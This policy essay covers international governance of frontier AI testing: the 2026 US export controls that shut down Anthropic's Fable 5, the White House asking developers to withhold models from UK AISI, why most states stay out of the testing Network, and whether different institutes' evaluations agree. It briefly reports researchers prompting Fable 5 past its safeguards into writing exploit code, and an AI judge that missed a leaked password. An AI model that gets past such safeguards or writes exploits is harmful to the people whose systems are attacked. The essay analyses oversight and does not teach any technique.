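The most obvious difficulty is that neither the United States nor China, where most of the leading developers are based, has signed the September call or, in the lists published by 10 November, the Paris Declaration. Rules that bind only states without frontier developers would do little to get a model tested before its release. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris discussions but did not sign. In September, President Trump gathered technology executives, who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). China has its own proposals for international governance.

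Supporters can point out that lists of signatories grow. The UK, France and Japan did not sign the September call but had signed the Paris Declaration by 10 November, though the declaration asked less of them. Companies can also sign when their governments don't. The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, which allows other governments to hold them publicly to their promises. Google and Meta, two of the largest American developers, did not sign.

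Market access would be a stronger lever. A government can make an evaluation a condition of selling a model in its country, whatever the developer's home government has signed, and the EU's rules for general-purpose models already apply to foreign companies. Sierra Leone could hardly impose such a condition alone, since a company could stay out of its market, but 20 or 50 countries with the same rule would be harder to ignore. This is a good practical argument for common rules. The condition would work less well for models with downloadable weights, which users can get from anywhere, and not at all for models that a company uses only internally, over which the home government has far more power than anyone else.

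Ana Palacio, a former Spanish foreign minister, argues in *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* (2026) that a framework can't be presented as a European project, an American instrument or an alliance against China, and that its legitimacy depends on including developing economies. If ten governments write the rules first, the others have an easy reason to reject them later. But including more countries doesn't guarantee that the United States or China would accept the rules, as the American vote against the UN panel's members suggests.

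The UN process is also slow. It took nearly two years to get from the Global Digital Compact to the UN panel's warning in June 2026. Over roughly the same period, the Network ran three joint exercises and published its first guidance. MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025) reports that in September 2025 more than 200 prominent figures, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. By early December 2026, governments had announced no such agreement. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that Guterres leaves office at the end of that month, so almost all of the year before the one-year deadline will fall under his successor.

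Wyckoff (2025) concludes that only networks and other distributed arrangements can respond to the pace of AI, and advises against consolidating global governance in one place. But Wyckoff also wants governments, companies and civil society in low- and middle-income countries to have more access to global standards bodies, because this would make the standards more legitimate and better suited to different needs. These positions are compatible if different bodies do different work. States could take their time negotiating matters that change slowly, such as which harms count, what an incident report must contain and who may see results. Technical institutes could then revise the tests every few months without a new vote.

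The signatories already act somewhat like this. Norway plans to make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). It also agreed to work with Britain on AI security and international governance in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These are again small groups, which can get work done while the wider talks continue but could also become an easy substitute for them.

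The division of work also partly answers the complaint about votes. If every state had one vote on whether a model is dangerous, governments with no evaluators could outvote the few that had examined it. None of the four proposals includes such a vote. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, offers one alternative. All its members meet once a year, a board of 35 takes many of the decisions, and professional inspectors do the checking. The board keeps some seats for the states most advanced in nuclear technology, and the members elect the rest by region.

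An AI agency could copy the structure, though its inspectors would find it harder to reach agreed results. Nuclear inspectors can weigh and count material, whereas capable AI testers can get conflicting scores, as the American and British institutes did with o1. The board would sometimes have to decide on evidence that experts interpret differently, and in those cases its membership would matter a great deal. Even in a year when Bolivia had no seat, it could vote for a Latin American member, ask for a test in Quechua and read the results, none of which it can count on today.

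## The case for the developer's own government testing first

A new model that is good at finding flaws in software can find them in the computer systems of its developer's home country. Some American officials therefore want that country's government to have the model first, so that its staff can find and fix flaws in their own systems before anyone else sees the model. An ally's testing institute would then have to wait, however competent it is.

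In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to temporarily withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute. A senior Trump administration official said the aim was to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The official also said the United States should go first "because they're American companies".

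The security argument is stronger than the one about nationality. The same ability that helps a defender repair a network helps an attacker break into it, so it matters a great deal who has the model first. A head start of a few weeks does defenders little good if an attacker gets the model in the meantime. Each additional party with access adds staff, accounts and computers that a spy could target. Testers are especially attractive targets because they often work with models without safeguards and keep records of which attacks succeeded.

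The home government can also do more with a finding. It has legal authority over the developer, and it knows things about its own defences that it wouldn't tell even a close ally. Allies may benefit too, because British hospitals and American government departments run much of the same software. A patch written for one protects the other, provided American agencies report the flaw to the software's maker and don't keep it for their own spying.

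### From the June order to the August framework

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 gave priority to American systems. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists national security, military and civilian federal systems as the ones agencies should defend first. Lennett (2026) describes how this should work in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The Treasury leads a clearinghouse that looks for software flaws, confirms them and coordinates patches. Agencies had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and to set a threshold for a "covered frontier model". The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models meet that threshold.

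Developers can give the government such a model up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, but Trump shelved it after pressure from technology executives. The final order states that it creates no mandatory licence or clearance.

Ten days later, the administration took much more forceful action. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both versions to all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying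 Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both versions off for everyone.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the flaws minor and previously known. The company later reported that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding. It also reported that CAISI had tested the safeguards before and after the fix and agreed that they were extremely strong.

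On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of more than 100 trusted American organisations, including many of the country's largest companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). OpenAI announced the same day that it was delaying the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It gave the model to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI objected to making this process the long-term default, saying it keeps the best tools from "cyber defenders, and global partners who need them", Cybersecurity Dive reported.

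Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Mythos 5 returned only to the approved American organisations, while Anthropic negotiated with the government over access for others, including international partners. Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and staff and computing power to test them.

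Stanciuc reported that the voluntary testing framework Trump ordered in June was ready by early August and that, according to a White House official, talks on the next steps were under way. After June, however, a developer considering declining knows that the government has already forced one company to switch off a model worldwide. Lutnick also reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments.

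### How UK AISI lost its access and regained it

On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved American organisations. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), the company did not give the model to UK AISI, although similar US bodies had access. This was the first time the institute had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners, including international ones, as quickly as possible.

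Anthropic then launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the same day. Two days later, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) connects the request to that week's launches. A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg. Both companies declined to comment.

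The American official quoted by Politico said the United States had followed this policy with every new frontier model. This is hard to reconcile with what happened in June, since Anthropic had worked with both the US government and UK AISI to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Either the policy was newer than the official suggested, or it had previously allowed an ally to test at the same time.

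The administration reversed the request in October, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October that Reuters summarised in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). American developers could again give UK AISI early access without getting into trouble with the White House. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reported on 12 October that the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had said the institute would keep its pre-release access.

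The reversal came about six weeks after the launch of Mythos 5.1. Britain regained access, but on the old voluntary basis, so a future White House request could interrupt it again. The British government seems to have drawn a similar conclusion, since it was preparing to call for international regulation at the same time (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*).

### How an export control can cover the use of a model

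Export controls limit what American companies may send abroad. The Commerce Department can impose them very quickly, without public consultation, by sending a single company a confidential "is informed" letter that requires it to get a licence for a certain export. The controls also apply inside the United States, where releasing controlled technology to a foreigner counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Rozenshtein writes that in June the government enforced such controls on access to an AI model for the first time.

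It is unclear whether using a model counts as an export. A person in London who uses Fable 5 sends a question over the internet and gets an answer, while the model's weights stay on the company's servers. The legal case for a ban depends on what the government treats as the export.

| What counts as the export | Who would be affected | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who handle them, and anyone abroad who is sent a copy | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
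| Dangerous answers, such as help with a cyberattack | Foreign users who could obtain them | A ban on all foreign use makes sense only if the safeguards fail to block such answers |
| Any use of the running model | All foreign users | Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules |

The June letter used the broadest of these readings. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to foreign remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that, under a 2016 rule, potential access to a technology is not the same as receiving it. The government could answer that foreign laboratories can use distillation, which means questioning a model many thousands of times and training their own on the answers. But the deemed-export rule excludes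 the version of a program that runs on a computer, even though people can, with great effort, reconstruct the source code from it.

The letter was also weak because it cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia but applied to foreigners from every country, including Britain. Rozenshtein finds the government's legal authority plausible, while the Harvard Law Review calls it novel and uncertain. Someone sued on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later without settling the legal question.

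The June order made no exception for allied governments, so while it was in force, Anthropic would have needed an American licence to let British officials test Fable 5. The September request was not legally binding, but the companies knew an order could follow.

Britain has no comparable power, because UK AISI depends on the developers' consent. Parliament could make a test a condition of selling a model in Britain, but if the United States banned the export, the developer could not obey both governments and still sell in Britain. It would probably give up the British market, which is far smaller than the American one.

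In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis argues that allies should not read the June order as a deliberate "kill switch" against them. That seems right, since American users lost Fable 5 too. But an ally that plans its security around American models also has to consider the harm Washington can do to it by accident.

### What a second tester adds

The Fable 5 case lends some support to having more testers. The US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours trying to get round the model's safeguards before launch. Amazon's researchers still found a bypass, which the US government learned of within three days of the release. If the bypass was as serious as Sacks said, two governments had missed a serious fault, and another independent tester would have been useful. If it was as minor as Anthropic said, the US government had overreacted, and a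 second government's assessment might have shortened the shutdown. The 2024 tests of o1, in which the US and British institutes got conflicting cyber scores, also lend some support to having more testers.

The second test should therefore happen before release, though it doesn't have to start on the same day as the first.

A second government can also check the motives of the first. CEPA, a Washington think tank, objects that the administration shut down a model that both governments had reviewed, after one company complained and while the administration was in litigation with Anthropic over another matter. Rozenshtein notes that the administration reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. A developer or a foreign government could reasonably suspect that the order was political, though these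 facts don't prove it.

A home government might also be too lenient with a company it wants to succeed. Under the new framework, outsiders would struggle to detect either error because the NSA's test is classified. The secrecy has a purpose, but Britain can hardly accept an American result in place of its own test without knowing what the Americans measured.

### What allies lose when they have to wait

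The harm to Britain depends on who can use the model. Only American organisations received Mythos 5.1, so the model put few British users at direct risk. Britain mainly lost early warning. UK AISI could not find out what the strongest cyber model could do to British networks, and British defenders could not use it to look for flaws. This lost time matters because models of similar strength from other developers, some with downloadable weights, may follow within months.

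General release is different because British banks and hospitals can start using the model on launch day. If UK AISI hasn't tested it by then, the British government has to rely on an American judgement based on American priorities. UK AISI can still test the model afterwards, but by then people in Britain are already exposed and the developer has less reason to make expensive changes. So if the American review continues up to the launch, only the United States has time to prepare.

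The risk of leaks could partly justify this drawback, but the argument weakens as more organisations get access to a model. In June the government approved Mythos 5 for more than 100 organisations. Lutnick's letter also covered their foreign employees (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*), so a British citizen working for one of these companies could use the model. Giving it to one government institute that had already handled unprotected Anthropic models would have added fairly little risk by comparison.

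The argument that sharing a model more widely raises the risk of a leak is much stronger in the first days of testing, when only the developer and a few officials have the model. Adding one more institute then increases the risk considerably, particularly if it receives a version without safeguards. UK AISI's 2026 incident with its cyber agents shows that experienced testers make mistakes too.

### Whether a short home review would be enough

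Thirty days is long compared with past testing periods. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists how long outside testers were given. METR, an American non-profit that tests how well models act on their own, had six days with OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024, seven with an early version of GPT-4.5, and three weeks with GPT-5 in 2025. These tests were narrower than a government might want, and short periods often constrained the testers. Still, a well-staffed government should be able to learn the most important things about a model's cyber abilities in 30 days.

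Repairs can also be quick when the fault is in the model. Anthropic and the government took 18 days in June to review Amazon's report, train a new filter and test it. Faults in government networks will often take longer, because agencies run old software that they can't easily replace or switch off. A realistic aim is to find the most dangerous flaws and fix those first. If "secure" meant that every flaw was fixed, the review would never end and no ally would ever get the model. A month may be enough to find and fix the most dangerous flaws, though that depends on how many serious ones a new model finds.

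A staged review would keep most of the benefit of going first. The American government could test a new model alone for two weeks, and UK AISI could join for the two weeks before release. The developer would wait no longer than the 30 days that the June order already allows, and UK AISI would have about as long with the model as METR had with OpenAI's o3 in 2025. If the first two weeks revealed something alarming, the Americans could ask for more time alone with the model. The two governments could also limit what the British testers learn about American weaknesses.

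American officials might reply that two weeks is too short to test the most capable models, and in some cases they could be right. That would justify a longer period with a fixed end, but the September request, as reported, set no end date. A developer that plans to launch in a month needs to know when it may contact UK AISI, which in turn needs to know when to have its staff and computers ready.

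Home priority also looks less attractive to American officials when other countries claim it. If Washington may test first because Anthropic is American, Beijing may test first because Moonshot AI is Chinese, and Paris because Mistral is French. A Chinese review could find flaws in software that American agencies use, giving China the same head start that the White House wants for itself. Most governments have no frontier developer and would never test first, so the date when other governments may start testing matters most to them.

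## Why most countries stay out

Most governments without a frontier developer don't test frontier models at all. The Network appears to have gained no members since its launch. Governments rarely publish their reasons for not joining, so outsiders have to infer them from what governments do.

At least seven explanations are plausible, and each would leave a different pattern in who takes part.

| Explanation | What should be true if it is right |
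|---|---|
| Too few staff and too little computing power | Rich states take part and poor ones do not |
| No access to unreleased models | Members get early access that outsiders cannot get |
| No invitation | States join soon after the members ask them |
| Little influence over the rules | Outsiders ask for a say, and join where they get one |
| Distrust of the organisers | Outsiders also avoid other AI agreements with the American and British governments |
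| Domestic politics | A state's participation changes with its government's priorities, while its capacity stays the same |
| Waiting for others' results | Outsiders use published tests and guidance but pay for none |

More than one reason may apply to the same country. Kenya and Singapore are useful test cases because they are active members but have no leading AI developer. India is a large country that is not a member, and the United States is a member but ran no tests in the later exercises.

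### Money and staff

A full institute is expensive, though not by the standards of a rich government. DSIT (2025), the British science ministry, planned £66 million for UK AISI in 2025–26, then £60 million a year until 2029–30, enough to maintain its current operations. The UK Space Agency is due to get about eleven times as much in 2026–27. According to DSIT's annual report for 2025–26, UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models.

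CAISI is much smaller. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* gives it a base of $11 million and asks for $16 million more, for a total of $27 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the total at $28 million. The extra money would pay for 34 new positions, including five evaluation scientists and two senior specialists in offensive cyber operations, at salaries between about $144,000 and $169,000. NIST's whole AI programme, which includes CAISI, has 93 positions in 2026. NIST expects to publish eight rapid evaluations of frontier models in 2027 with the increase and four without it. These sums leave out other agencies that test models, such as the NSA, so they understate what the United States spends.

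Canada founded its institute in 2024 with C$50 million over five years, roughly a tenth of the British budget. Even that would be a lot for Sierra Leone or Barbados, and money alone would not be enough to recruit people who know how to test a frontier model.

Lack of capacity probably keeps many of the poorest states out, but it does not explain membership well overall. Kenya belongs to the Network, while Norway and the United Arab Emirates, which are far richer, do not. Singapore has helped lead all three joint exercises even though it has no leading developer.

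Taking part also costs much less than running a full institute. For the third exercise, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources drew on researchers from five outside organisations, including the data arm of the national science agency, a university institute and a security company. Kenya appears to have contributed without running any tests itself. A country's capacity seems to affect which jobs it can do as a member more than whether it can join.

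### Early access to models

Joining the Network brings little access to unreleased models, because developers decide separately whom to trust with them. Kenya, for example, does not appear to have received a model early. Even Britain, which coordinates the Network, temporarily lost its early access.

India got access to a Mythos model without joining, but reports conflict on how. In early June, Rediff's *Indian Firms Gain Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI For Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that Indian agencies and companies already had access through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing critical software. A month later S. Krishnan, the most senior civil servant at India's IT ministry, said India was still discussing access with the Americans, according to Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026). IANS's *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for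 Cybersecurity Boost* (2026) called US export restrictions a key obstacle. The American order of 12 June, which cut off foreign users, came between the first report and the other two and may explain the difference.

By early November, India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, had access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Officials quoted in Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026) said the agency would proceed slowly because "the cure should not be worse than the problem".

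CERT-In began testing without waiting for Mythos. According to Prokerala, Krishnan said that 60 to 70% of the planned cyber testing could use models India already had. Ten days later, the IANS report put the share of Mythos's capabilities that the substitutes offered at 60 to 70%, which is a different and much stronger claim.

Some American agencies also had to wait for access. The think tank IFP notes that the agency responsible for defending the country's critical infrastructure still lacked Mythos weeks after its release. Access seems to depend much more on a government's dealings with Washington and the developer than on membership of the Network. A state that never expects to see an unreleased model has less reason to pay for testers, though Kenya was in that position and still joined.

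### Invitations and influence

India attended the 2024 summit in Seoul, where the plan for the Network began. It was one of 27 countries that, with the EU, reaffirmed there that AI safety needs cooperation (Tech Policy Press, *India's AI Safety Institute*). But India was not in the smaller group that also agreed to launch a network of institutes, which was made up of the EU and ten other countries (Chaudhuri, 2024, *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes*).

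It is not publicly known whether anyone asked India to join later. Kenya did not sign the Seoul statement on the Network either, but it was a member by the launch six months later, so the founders were willing to add a state at that point. The Network appears to have published no application procedure, so a government may need a member to propose it. Some countries may therefore be outside the Network because nobody invited them, particularly small states that members don't think to ask. This explanation is less convincing for India, since the members planned to meet at India's AI summit in February 2026.

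Indian officials are more open about wanting influence. In October 2026, Sudeep Shrivastava, chief operating officer of the government's IndiaAI Mission, responded to a meeting between the American and Chinese leaders by asking that India and other countries be included in the consultation on AI rules, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). The Hindustan Times opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) warned that if India waits, others will define AI safety for the developing world and India "will inherit their answers".

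These are arguments for joining. A state that wants influence would stay out only if it expected the other members to ignore it, or if it thought the real decisions were made elsewhere. The first worry has some basis, since Kenya has contributed to the exercises but not led one. But Singapore's experience suggests that a small state can have considerable influence if it brings skilled testers. The second worry may be the more serious one for India, because Shrivastava was talking about regulation and the Network writes non-binding testing guidance.

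### India's own reasons

Indian policymakers were divided about an institute from the start. Supporters told Chaudhuri it could give the government technical skills it lacked and stop rich countries from dominating global norms. Sceptics in industry and government feared another layer of bureaucracy, and some asked whether India was considering the idea only because the West wanted it to. Chaudhuri reports that negotiators in an earlier forum, the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, thought access to computing power mattered at least as much as safety.

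The government announced an institute in January 2025 but had still not formally set it up in October 2026. Business Standard reports that 13 projects on safe and trusted AI are under way, and that Shrivastava's mission plans to add more once the institute exists. It also quotes Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, who said India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark".

AI regulation has moved slowly too. On 8 October, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper within a month. It had not appeared by 6 December, and the ministry cited developments in advanced AI models as the reason for the delay, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

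These delays explain only part of India's absence. The Network also admits government offices that are not AI safety institutes, so India's IT ministry could have taken part while the institute was being set up.

Distrust of the organisers is a weaker explanation. IANS's *India, Australia sign AI security declaration amid growing competition over advanced tech* (2026) reports that India and Australia joined eight other countries in a US-led declaration on protecting AI supply chains in November 2026. A government that refused to work with Washington would not have signed the declaration or given its cybersecurity agency an American model.

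India has also stayed out of the Chinese alternative, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which has 29 participating countries. The Week's opinion article *The geopolitics of AI* (2026) suggests security concerns and geopolitical alignments as possible reasons, and warns that India risks isolation.

A wish to avoid depending on any foreign power fits this record better. Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reported that the Indian government may ask sectors such as defence and aerospace to prefer Indian models and avoid foreign frontier systems. Officials who don't want to rely on foreign models may also be reluctant to rely on foreign assessments of them. Joint testing would reduce that reliance, since Indian staff would learn to check the assessments themselves, but it would also tie India to methods that other governments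 had largely written.

### The United States as an absent member

The United States ran no tests in the Network's later exercises, though CAISI kept testing models outside the Network. A lack of skill therefore cannot be the reason, and domestic priorities are a better explanation.

In March, NIST (2026) listed five areas of focus for CAISI: spreading AI through the American economy, shaping the international environment so that other countries adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure use of American AI, and protecting it from adversaries. Developing test methods with other governments is not on the list. The budget request to Congress similarly justifies the new money by citing America's "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors", and it names Chinese models among those that CAISI should analyse. The joint assessment CAISI published in 2026 was of a Chinese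 model, Kimi K3, which roughly fits these priorities.

CAISI may also have had little time to spare. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that the centre has the right expertise but lacks money, authority and influence, and that it had only a minor role in the decisions to restrict Fable and Mythos. But the White House and Congress set its budget, so this shortage also reflects political choices. The priorities may be shifting again, since a NIST page now calls the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

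All of this evidence is circumstantial. The United States may have judged that it would learn little from the exercises, or that it could read the published reports instead.

### Waiting for someone else to pay

States outside the Network can read those reports too. UK AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and anyone can download the Network's guidance or the assessment of Kimi K3. Few governments would admit to staying out because others will pay for the work, so there is little direct evidence of this motive. A hypothetical example shows how strong it could be.

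Suppose that ten states can each build an institute for 20 units, and that each institute carries out one assessment. Every state that sees an assessment gains 3 units from it. If all results are public, a state that builds an institute pays 20 units and gains 3 from the extra assessment, a net loss of 17 however many institutes already exist. All ten states therefore wait, and no assessments are carried out.

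This is a bad outcome for all of them, because a single assessment is worth 30 units to the ten states together and costs 20. If all ten built institutes, each would pay 20 units and see ten assessments worth 30 to it, leaving it 10 units better off than if none had. But any one of them could then do better still by closing its institute, because it would pay nothing and still see the other nine assessments, worth 27.

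Now suppose only members see the results. The *k*th state to join sees *k* assessments, so its gain is 3*k* − 20.

| Joining as member number | Net gain if results are public | Net gain if only members see results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −17 | −17 |
| 3 | −17 | −11 |
| 6 | −17 | −2 |
| 7 | −17 | +1 |
| 10 | −17 | +10 |

Members benefit only once at least seven states have joined. A group of that size is stable because any state that leaves loses all the results. But the first state to join loses 17 units, and with six members each still loses 2. Seven states would therefore have to join at the same time, or the first six would have to be confident that a seventh would follow.

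Secrecy is also wasteful. A group of seven would keep from the other three states seven assessments that would be worth 21 units to each of them. Sending the assessments would require no resources from the members.

Sharing the cost works better than either arrangement. If seven states split the bill for one institute, each pays a little under 3 units and gains 3, so each comes out slightly ahead even when the results are public. If all ten contribute, each pays only 2. Every state would still prefer the others to pay, so they would need an agreement under which nobody pays until enough have signed.

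The example leaves out several things. States differ in how much they value a test, and Britain and the United States evidently valued their own enough to start without waiting for others. Ten assessments of the same model are usually worth less than ten times as much as one. Institutes also train staff and earn the trust of developers. Testers publish some findings and give others only to the developer, so results are partly public. A state can also join without paying for a whole institute, as Kenya did.

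Small states are probably more tempted to wait than India is. CERT-In wanted its own access to Mythos because it cannot learn from a British report on the model which Indian systems the model could break into. Bolivia has the same need in principle, but fewer people who could act on the findings.

### What might bring more states in

Work suited to a country's languages or local knowledge has the best record so far. Kenya has taken part through its fraud tasks and its work in Kiswahili. Such work also fits the example above, since a state that puts in 2 units and gets back 3 benefits from contributing even if everyone sees the results.

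India would be an obvious candidate. The members have already tested safeguards in Hindi and Telugu without India, and Indian annotators would know which answers break Indian law or could cause harm locally. Taking part could also give Indian researchers a reason to build the safety benchmarks that Vatsa finds missing. This approach is less useful for testing cyber or biological capabilities, which depends less on language and more on secure laboratories.

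Sharing staff and computing power would address those harder fields, but there is less evidence that it works across borders. Australia's use of outside researchers shows that a government can put together a testing team without employing everyone in it. Internationally, the closest example is the AI for Good Lab of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. The lab has ten pilot countries from Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Gulf, and India contributes its model of shared computing and open datasets, according to Prokerala's *India partners as pilot country with ITU to bridge AI gap* (2026). A workshop in New Delhi in October discussed a common "sandbox", a controlled setting to check the fairness, robustness and safety of AI systems before wider use. This work is mainly meant to make local applications work well. The lab does not appear to test frontier models for dangerous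 capabilities, although its computers and some of its staff could be useful for that.

A regional institute would spread the cost over several governments, as in the example of the seven states. The EU's AI Office already represents 27 countries in the Network, so Estonia and Malta can take part without each having an institute. But the EU had a common budget, executive and AI law to build on. Caribbean or West African states would first have to agree on who hosts the laboratory, who pays when a member falls behind, and which governments may see a sensitive result. No other region appears to have set up such an institute.

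Observer status would be the easiest remedy, but there is almost no direct evidence about it. The Network already opens some meetings to non-members. UK AISI reports that companies and civil society organisations attended the one in Seoul in July 2026, and non-member governments could presumably attend on similar terms. They would learn how testers work and get to know them, but an observer that only listens gains little more than it would from reading the Network's publications carefully.

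Observer status would be more useful if observers could comment on drafts. The members are about to write guidance on testing AI agents, and a country that joined that work now could change the text before it becomes usual practice. India has skilled engineers and complains mainly about being left out of writing the rules, so the chance to comment would probably be a better offer than more computing power. Sierra Leone would need trained staff first.

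## Whether testers in different countries get the same result

A government that relies on another country's test results has to assume that its own testers would have found much the same. The Network's three joint exercises are the best public evidence on whether that assumption holds. The models they tested are now old, so the scores matter only as evidence about methods.

Institutes that tested the same model initially got scores that differed by several points, and in one case by more than nine. They could usually work out why, but this took shared code and long joint reviews. Some of the gaps came from choices on which competent testers can reasonably disagree.

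### Arithmetic and reading in the pilot

In the pilot of late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave Llama-3.1 405B the same two English tests, GSM8K and SQuAD2.0. GSM8K consists of school arithmetic word problems. SQuAD2.0 contains questions about short texts. Some can't be answered from the text, and a model loses points for inventing an answer. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes published the scores by country.

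| Institute | GSM8K, first score | GSM8K, after corrections | SQuAD2.0 (F1) | Prompts on SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% | 77.5 | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8% | 94.8% | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4% | 96.4% | 82.7 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

On GSM8K, all three institutes showed the model eight solved problems and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the United States used the same eight problems, yet Singapore's first score was 6.5 points lower. The testers exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together and found two causes, neither related to arithmetic. One was parsing, the step in which a program picks the final answer out of the model's reasoning. If the program is written for a different format, it marks a correct answer as wrong. The other was the token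 limit, which caps the length of the output and can cut the model off before it reaches an answer. Once the testers had dealt with both, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

The British score stayed 1.6 points below the American one, more than the margins of about half a point that the two institutes reported. The Network described the corrected results as aligned, and for most purposes they were. But the UK's score would still have fallen below a 95% threshold that the other two countries' scores exceeded.

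The scores on SQuAD2.0 are F1 scores, which combine precision (*P*, how much of the model's answer is right) and recall (*R*, how much of the right answer the model gave) in the formula 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). A model with 90% precision and 60% recall gets 72, less than the simple average of 75.

The gaps here came from different approaches to prompting, not from mistakes. The American institute had spent extra time improving its prompts, while the other two had deliberately kept theirs basic. If a law had required stronger safeguards for any model scoring 80 or more, Llama would have met the threshold in the United States but not in Britain or Singapore. Any threshold between 73.3 and 82.7 would have led to different results across the three countries.

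The more useful score depends on whether a government is worried about a determined attacker or wants to know what ordinary users will get.

The American institute also ran a multiple-choice test in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the testers had given it worked examples only in English, which may have lowered its scores in the other languages. Members concluded that they needed native speakers, and they discussed pre-registration, in which testers commit to their settings before seeing any results.

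### Ten languages and two kinds of judge

In the language exercise of February 2025, Singapore's institute tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, with the translated prompts about crime, privacy and other harms. Vij and colleagues report that one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%, on average across languages. Most languages scored slightly below English, but on privacy English scored up to 14 points below the best other language.

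Japan and Australia then repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests with the same settings on slightly different computing set-ups. This was the exercise's most direct check on whether two countries get the same result, but Vij and colleagues don't compare the scores side by side.

They report that the AI judge and the human reviewers disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, with the highest rates in Telugu (15.0%) and Japanese (18.9%). In one set of 400 answers to Japanese prompts, the human reviewers rejected 81. The AI judge rejected 41 of those and no others. The model's acceptability rate was therefore 79.8% according to the humans and 89.8% according to the AI. If one country had used human reviewers and another an AI judge, they could have reported rates ten points apart for the same answers, on different sides of an 80% threshold.

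The AI judge most often misjudged answers that began with a warning and then gave the harmful help anyway. It also made more obvious mistakes. In a French test, the model had to keep the password "Delta012" secret. It replied that it could not reveal the password but could confirm that it was not "Delta012". The judge ruled that the model had kept the password secret, even though the reply contained it.

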